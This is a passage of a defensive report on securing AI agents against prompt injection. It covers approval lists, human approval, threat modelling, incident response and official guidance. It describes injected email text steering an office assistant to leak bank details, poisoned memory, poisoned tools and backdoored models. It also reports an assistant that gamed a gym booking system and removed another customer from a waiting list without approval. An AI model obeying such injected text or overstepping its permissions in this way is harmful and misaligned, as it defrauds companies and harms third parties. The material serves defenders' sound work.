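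A list of approved destinations for outgoing traffic can stop data theft regardless of what the hostile text contains. Willison recommended in 2023 that assistants show links and images only from approved addresses. The attacks on Superhuman and Microsoft 365 Copilot got past such lists through approved services, so a list should name particular services and functions instead of whole companies. Such a list is practical for an assistant that writes to a few colleagues, but an agent that researches the open web needs to contact sites that nobody has approved.

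### Human approval

When software cannot decide whether to allow an action, it usually asks the user for approval. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code can read files by itself but asks before taking other actions, according to Kolluri and colleagues. An attentive person with the right information can stop an attack that every automatic check has missed.

Willison doubted in 2023 that asking users for approval would work for long, because he expected "dialog fatigue" to teach people to click OK as quickly as possible. Debenedetti and colleagues list the same problem among CaMeL's limits. In his later post, Willison adds the case of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The arguments are plausible, but they and the single anecdote do not show how quickly people's attention declines or how many hostile requests they approve.

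Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions in successful AgentDojo runs that needed a person's approval because they did not comply with the policies. Basic information-flow control reduced this number by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks, since the software could recognise many actions as safe. The researchers assumed that the person approved every request, so the results do not measure the quality of the person's decisions.

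Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving each later action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without user approval than FIDES, an earlier Microsoft design, and cut the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

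Endorsement makes each decision more important. A manager who endorses an email also endorses any hidden text in it. The software should therefore show exactly what the model will receive, along with its source. If an address has changed, it should also show the old one.

### Do these designs make agents less useful?

People use agents to handle requests that no programmer planned for. *APEX* (2026) argues that rules written in advance cannot cover such varied tasks, and that rules strict enough to be safe also block work the user wanted. CaMeL's drop in performance in the banking tests supports this objection, since Garby and colleagues attribute it to restrictions so strict that they made many tasks impossible.

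Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because it gives the protected agent no human help but lets the unprotected agent take every action without approval. In practice, an unprotected agent with serious permissions would have to ask its user about many of those actions, so a fair test would allow both agents the same number of questions. This argument is strong where companies already require approvals, but it matters less to users who have switched them off.

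Some designs also recover flexibility by relaxing the separation in a controlled way. In FIDES, the planning model works one step at a time and may read untrusted data, but the software then restricts its actions. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on computer use, the version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Randori lets the plan specify in advance which untrusted data a sensitive action may use. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on, but it enforced only some of those policies.

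*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents must be able to change their plans, and proposes separate approval of each plan and its policies, with a person involved when the goal is unclear. But when an agent changes its plan based on what it has read, an attacker gets another chance to influence that plan. The approval step must then provide some of the protection that strict separation provided.

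How much a secure design restricts an agent depends heavily on the job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) works through ten applications, from simple computer assistants to software engineering agents, and argues that suitable designs can protect them without restricting them too much. Finding a quote and reporting the total follows a predictable sequence, so a fixed plan gives up little flexibility. But a request to do whatever the supplier's email asks lets the sender choose the agent's actions, and no design can prevent that while still obeying the email freely. For such requests, the assistant could prepare drafts and leave the manager to send them.

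## What must defenders change in their threat models?

The expense application's threat model starts with the people who might connect to it. An agent's threat model also has to include everyone whose words, pictures or code could reach the model, most of whom never connect to the agent. It has to allow for one of their attacks succeeding, because models trained to resist attacks sometimes fail to do so, and even strict designs leave some decisions to the model or its user.

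### A procedure in six steps

Dehghantanha recommends first listing the agent's tools and data, its possible attackers and the worst outcomes. The steps below extend that list to everything the model reads or learns from.

1. List every source that can write to the context window, the memory or the training data.
2. Record who controls each source, including anyone who could take over the account or server behind it.
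3. Assume that once untrusted content has entered, an attacker may choose any action that the agent's permissions allow.
4. List the harms those actions could cause, and mark the ones that nobody could undo.
5. Place controls between the sources and the harms.
6. Plan how to stop the agent, find out what happened and restore a clean state.

Step 3 is the biggest change from older practice. The attacker may choose any action the permissions allow, including those the task doesn't need. For the supplier's quote, the task needs one mail search, one attachment and one message, but the permissions cover every email and shared file and messages to anyone. Least privilege reduces the set of allowed actions, and so does a plan fixed in advance, as in CaMeL. Some risk remains even if only the needed actions are allowed, because the message to the finance team could still contain a false total.

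The assumption applies as long as the hostile content stays in the context window. It covers private data the assistant read earlier in the session, since that data is in the same window. If the assistant saved a note while the hostile content was present, it also applies to every later session that retrieves the note.

This is deliberately pessimistic. Most injection attempts against the newest models fail, and a company can use measured success rates to decide which risks to deal with first. But a low success rate is a poor reason to ignore a harm the company could not survive, because an attacker can keep trying.

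### Attacker positions

Kim and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have when the attack runs.

| Position | What the attacker can reach | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| External | Material that the agent may read or use | Indirect prompt injection, false data without instructions, poisoned tools |
| User-level | The agent's input | Direct prompt injection, including hostile text added to an honest user's request |
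| Internal | Parts of the agent itself | Poisoned model, poisoned memory |

Kim and colleagues consider the internal position the most damaging but the least practical. Defenders should not treat memory or model poisoning as a low priority for that reason, because outsiders may be able to poison either one by sending an email or publishing a web page.

Dehghantanha adds an attacker who takes over a service that the agent trusts. If someone hijacks a colleague's email account, hostile instructions can arrive from an approved sender. A list of trusted senders therefore reduces the number of possible attackers but does not make messages from those senders safe.

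User-level attacks matter most when several people share an agent. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), an employee outside the IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it. To prevent this, the software has to check that both the agent and the person asking have permission for an action before allowing it.

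### From insertion to activation

Truong-Le and colleagues divide an attack into six stages. The last one belongs to the defender.

| Stage | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Insertion | A stranger emails a false bank account number for a supplier |
| Exposure and selection | The assistant finds the email while searching for the supplier |
| Interpretation and planning | The model accepts the number as the supplier's new account |
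| Activation and action | The assistant gives the number to the finance team |
| Persistence and propagation | The assistant saves the number as a note, and the finance team's assistant copies it |
| Detection, containment and recovery | The real supplier asks for its money, and the company stops the assistant and removes the notes |

The central point of their review is that an attack can take effect long after it enters a system, and in a different part of it. They identified 284 attacks in their 98 sources and recorded where each one entered and what activated it. Some took effect as soon as the model processed the hostile content, including 28 that entered through outside material such as web pages. But 33 entered through a tool's description and took effect when the agent chose or called a tool. Another 22 were in skills and took effect when code ran, 13 were in a model or its add-ons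 and needed a trigger, and 10 entered when a memory was written and took effect when the agent recalled it.

These figures do not measure how long the delays were, and an agent may call a tool seconds after reading its description. They also reflect what researchers chose to study, so they cannot show which attacks are most common.

Defenders still have to account for delay. A test that ends after one session will miss a poisoned memory that takes effect in the next. A filter that examines an email on arrival cannot take into account what the manager will ask for in three months, and a check on the eventual payment message may have no information that the account number came from a stranger. The system has to record the number's origin when the email arrives and make that record available to the payment check.

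### The threat model for the office assistant

The table applies the six steps to five sources. The third-party tool is the currency converter.

| Source | Who can influence it | When an attack could take effect | Worst harms | Controls | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Anyone who knows the address, or who has taken over a supplier's or colleague's account | When a search returns the email, possibly months later | The assistant sends bank details to a stranger or gives the finance team a false account number | Allow messages only to approved recipients; confirm new bank details by calling a known phone number | Quarantine the email and its copies; review every message the assistant has sent since reading it |
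| Screenshots | Suppliers, advertisers and anyone whose post is on the screen | When the model processes the image | The same as for mail, plus harmful clicks and misread prices | Check each requested action; show the manager the exact image the model received | Save that image as evidence; reverse the changes that the clicks made |
| Memory | Anyone whose claims the assistant might save, and anyone with access to the store | In any later session that retrieves the note | A false account number redirects many payments | Record the source of each note; require approval for changes to addresses and bank details | Restore a clean snapshot; review the assistant's actions since the first bad note |
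| Third-party tool | Its supplier, or anyone who takes over the supplier's server | When the model reads the description or calls the tool | The tool collects private data or changes how the assistant uses email | Approve and pin the description; give the tool no access to mail or files | Disconnect the tool and revoke its credentials; review calls to all tools since its description was loaded |
| The model | Its developer, and anyone whose material went into its training | When a trigger appears, or at any time if the behaviour needs no trigger | Any action that the permissions allow, or answers that are subtly wrong | Enforce limits outside the model; check the source of any fine-tuning data | Switch to another tested model; remove suspect examples and retrain if the company fine-tuned it |

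The worst harms are similar in every row because all five sources influence the same model, which has one set of permissions. Limiting who the model can send messages to helps with every row, while an email filter helps with only one. A company with little time should start with the tools that can cause the most serious harm and work back to the sources.

The phone call to the supplier is an old protection against invoice fraud and involves no AI. It works even if the email, the assistant's memory and the manager are all wrong, as long as the phone number comes from an independent record.

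A harmless-looking tool can also lead to serious damage. The Australian Signals Directorate describes another hypothetical case, in which a purchasing agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments under the agent's name. The converter's risk therefore depends partly on what the assistant can do. Adding a payment tool to the assistant would change the worst harms in every row, so the company has to redo the table whenever permissions change.

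A row-by-row table can miss attacks that combine several sources, such as one in which an email becomes a note that later changes a message. Dehghantanha suggests drawing each path from the attacker's content to the harm and marking where a control could interrupt it. In this example, the company could require approval for the note, check the recipient of the message, or do both. For a similar reason, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding harm that arises from interactions between parts of a system, even when each part works as intended.

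The table also needs a row for users if several people share the assistant, and one for anyone who can edit the developer's instructions.

### Harm without an attacker

In 2026, AI developers' own agents reached outside systems without an attacker's prompting. The agent itself therefore belongs among the sources of harm.

Agents doing everyday tasks can also do more than their users wanted. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not undo the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

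Controls that track untrusted content might not catch this, because the request came from a genuine user. Limits on the action itself work whether or not there is an attacker. For example, the booking system could have refused to let one customer's assistant change another customer's place.

### How much researchers have tested the safeguards

Step 5 depends on knowing which controls work, and there is little evidence on this. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 452 safeguards and 660 links between a safeguard and an attack. They counted a link only if a source explicitly connected the two or tested the safeguard against that attack. For each link, they recorded whether anyone had tested it directly and how well the safeguard had worked.

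| Result | Links | Share of all links |
|---|---|---|
| Strong protection, with little attack success remaining | 32 | 4.8% |
| Partial protection, with important gaps | 107 | 16.2% |
| Limited protection | 139 | 21.1% |
| Not directly tested | 382 | 57.9% |

Only 278 of the 660 links had a direct test. An untested safeguard may still work, and a strong result applies only to the conditions of the test. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence that stops a fixed set of attacks can fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

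Most of the 452 safeguards try to prevent an attack (247) or detect one (141). Another 48 limit the damage, 14 repair what the attacker changed, and 2 support recovery. The recovery count may be too low, because the review lists audit logs under detection in one place and audit trails under recovery in another.

The totals also depend on judgement. Before the researchers resolved their differences, one coder had identified 412 safeguards and the other 218, with 172 in common. They agreed on the type of 69% of the safeguards they had both found. But reclassifying a few safeguards would not close the gap between the 388 for prevention and detection and the 16 for repair and recovery. The office assistant's recovery plan is therefore based on less research than its controls are.

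### Stopping and repairing a compromised agent

Suppose the finance team learns that it paid a supplier's invoice into a stranger's account, using an account number from the assistant. Dehghantanha recommends isolating the assistant first by revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic and freezing any queued actions. Responders then save the logs, the conversation, the retrieved passages and the memory. If they clean the memory before saving it, they may destroy the note that explains the payment.

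The logs have to connect what the model read with what it did. Dehghantanha's list includes the prompts, the identity and version of retrieved documents, the tool calls, the decisions of automatic policies and any human approvals, all with synchronised times. To make tampering visible, a company can link the records in a hash chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H calculates a short fingerprint of its input, and hᵢ is the fingerprint stored with record i. Changing one record changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate the fingerprints, so the company should keep copies of them on a system the agent cannot reach. A hash chain cannot show that a record was accurate or complete when it was written.

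The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review every request to delete logs. It warns that logs can be very large and repetitive, and that tools may act outside the area the company monitors. Full logs also contain a second copy of the manager's private mail, which is a reason to restrict access and delete old records. But if the false account number arrived in March and the company finds the fraud in June, logs kept for only 30 days will not contain the original email.

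Revoking credentials is easier if the assistant has its own identity and keys, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, instead of using the manager's. The company can then cut off the assistant without locking out the manager. The file server's log also shows which of them opened a file, though not whose words led the assistant to open it.

The company should also revoke the keys of connected tools and confirm that the old keys no longer work, because the token stolen from Cline remained valid after the maintainers fixed the original flaw. Revocation does not undo earlier changes, so a document that the assistant shared with a stranger stays shared until someone changes the setting.

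Before restoring the memory, responders should quarantine the hostile email, or the assistant may read it and save the same false number again. They can then restore the last clean snapshot and add back the legitimate notes written since. This works only if the company keeps snapshots for longer than the attack goes unnoticed. Responders should also check the finance team's assistant, which may have saved its own copy of the number.

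Replacing the model takes more work, so investigators should first check the other sources. They can replay the saved context in a sandbox, with and without the email. If the harmful request disappears without the email, the email probably caused it. If the request remains, they should examine the memory, the tool descriptions and the developer's instructions before suspecting the model. They have to repeat each test, because the same prompt can lead to different actions.

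Even when an email clearly caused a model to misbehave, it may have either misled a model with no backdoor or triggered a backdoor. If several other models ignore the same email, the company has more reason to suspect a backdoor, although its own model may simply be less resistant to prompt injection.

Switching to an earlier version of the model may not help, since that version may have been trained on the same poisoned data. A model from another developer is a better choice, but it may have been trained on some of the same web pages and will use the tools differently. The company should therefore test a second model in advance and repeat its security tests before reconnecting the assistant to real accounts. The company also needs a record of the prompts, policies and tool versions that worked.

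Dehghantanha recommends practising these steps and measuring how long it takes to contain the agent. After a real incident, the company should turn the attack into a test that every later version has to pass.

### What official and industry guidance recommends

Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced it on 30 April. CISA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, did so on 1 May.

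The agencies divide the risks into five groups. Privilege risks come from excessive permissions, and design risks come from poor configuration, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts. Behaviour risks include manipulation by attackers and harmful shortcuts taken by the agent. Structural risks arise when connected agents and tools spread each other's errors, and accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an action.

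The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. An office assistant that can read supplier bank details would not qualify. For agents that do qualify, the agencies recommend short-lived credentials, a gradual increase in autonomy, and human approval before actions with serious consequences. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also mentioned live monitoring and ways to interrupt an agent.

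The joint guidance contains dozens of recommendations but does not rank them or indicate how much each reduces the risk. Some need more caveats. For example, one suggestion is to have several agents check one another's outputs, but models can share a weakness, and in tests by Foerster and colleagues, attackers got past checks by other models.

For threat modelling, the agencies refer companies to OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS includes prompts that copy themselves, according to Dehghantanha. Such a catalogue is most useful for checking a finished threat model, because it can reveal a technique the company forgot. The agencies warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models may not fully cover attacks specific to agents.

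OWASP also has a list for agents, which the agencies include among their further resources. OWASP (2025) released it in December, several months before the joint guidance, after input from more than 100 contributors. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the ten risks, which the table applies to the office assistant.

| Risk | Example in the office assistant |
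|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an email makes it search for bank details |
| Tool misuse | It uses the messaging tool to send those details to a stranger |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone uses its stolen credentials |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The converter's supplier changes the tool's description |
| Unexpected code execution | It runs code from an email while trying to decode it |
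| Memory and context poisoning | It saves a false account number |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | It accepts a forged message from the finance team's assistant |
| Cascading failures | Other systems reuse its false total |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Its convincing explanation persuades the manager to approve a payment |
| Rogue agents | It hides a mistake or pursues a goal that nobody gave it |

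Sotiropoulos and colleagues link most of the risks to known incidents, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack. The categories overlap, and one email could cause at least four of them. Training data does not appear in any of the ten names, so a company that used only this list could overlook poisoning of the model.

The guidance takes mostly general frameworks from NIST. The agencies recommend NIST's zero trust guidance and go slightly further by calling for identity and permission checks at every request. These checks limit the use of stolen or outdated permissions, but they do not stop a misled assistant from using its valid ones.

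The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility among those who develop models, deploy agents, supply tools, run outside services and use the agents. In the office assistant's case, the purchasing manager's company may not be able to revoke a tool's access or switch the model itself, so the parties should agree in advance who can.

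The Frontier Model Forum also separates fixed controls, such as a block on outgoing traffic, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers. It recommends using both and warns against relying on detection alone. One of its examples is a link check that lets an agent automatically open only addresses that are already publicly indexed. An address containing a stolen secret would normally be new, so the check would block it.

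The agencies and the Frontier Model Forum both support narrow permissions, controls outside the model and human oversight of serious actions, but they disagree about how much risk to accept. The agencies advise against using agents for sensitive work for now, whereas the Forum leaves that option open to skilled users who accept more risk. As an industry body, the Forum has an interest in wider use, but it is also more open than the agencies about the drawbacks of restrictions and about people approving requests without reading them. The agencies' advice is the safer default for a company without its own security specialists.

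### Are these weaknesses new?

Dehghantanha argues that agents have a "qualitatively different" attack surface from earlier applications of language models. The Frontier Model Forum describes a new class of security challenges that existing frameworks were not designed to address. The government agencies put more emphasis on continuity and recommend managing AI security within existing frameworks, because AI systems are still IT systems with ordinary software, hardware and networks.

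The history of the confused deputy supports the agencies. Hardy described the basic problem in 1988, and least privilege and complete mediation are well-established principles. Several of the 2026 incidents also involved familiar mistakes, such as the unchecked clicks in Claude for Chrome and the stolen Cline token that stayed active. A company that treated agent security as a wholly separate subject could easily overlook such mistakes.

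But the old principles work best on software with a fixed task, a clear definition of valid input and code that a developer can patch, and the model at the centre of an agent has none of these.

Dehghantanha similarly rates removing active content, such as macros, from documents as a mature defence, but describes making retrieval resistant to poisoned passages as still "emerging" and in need of a lot of tuning. The Frontier Model Forum also considers conventional controls well suited to tools and the computers that agents run on, but less suited to the model and the software that directs it.

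Established security principles are still a sound guide to what an agent should be allowed to do, but they are less reliable for deciding what it can safely read, remember or learn from. A company that treats agents like any other software may take a valid login and a clean malware scan as proof that a request is legitimate, even though an agent can pass both checks while following an attacker's instructions.
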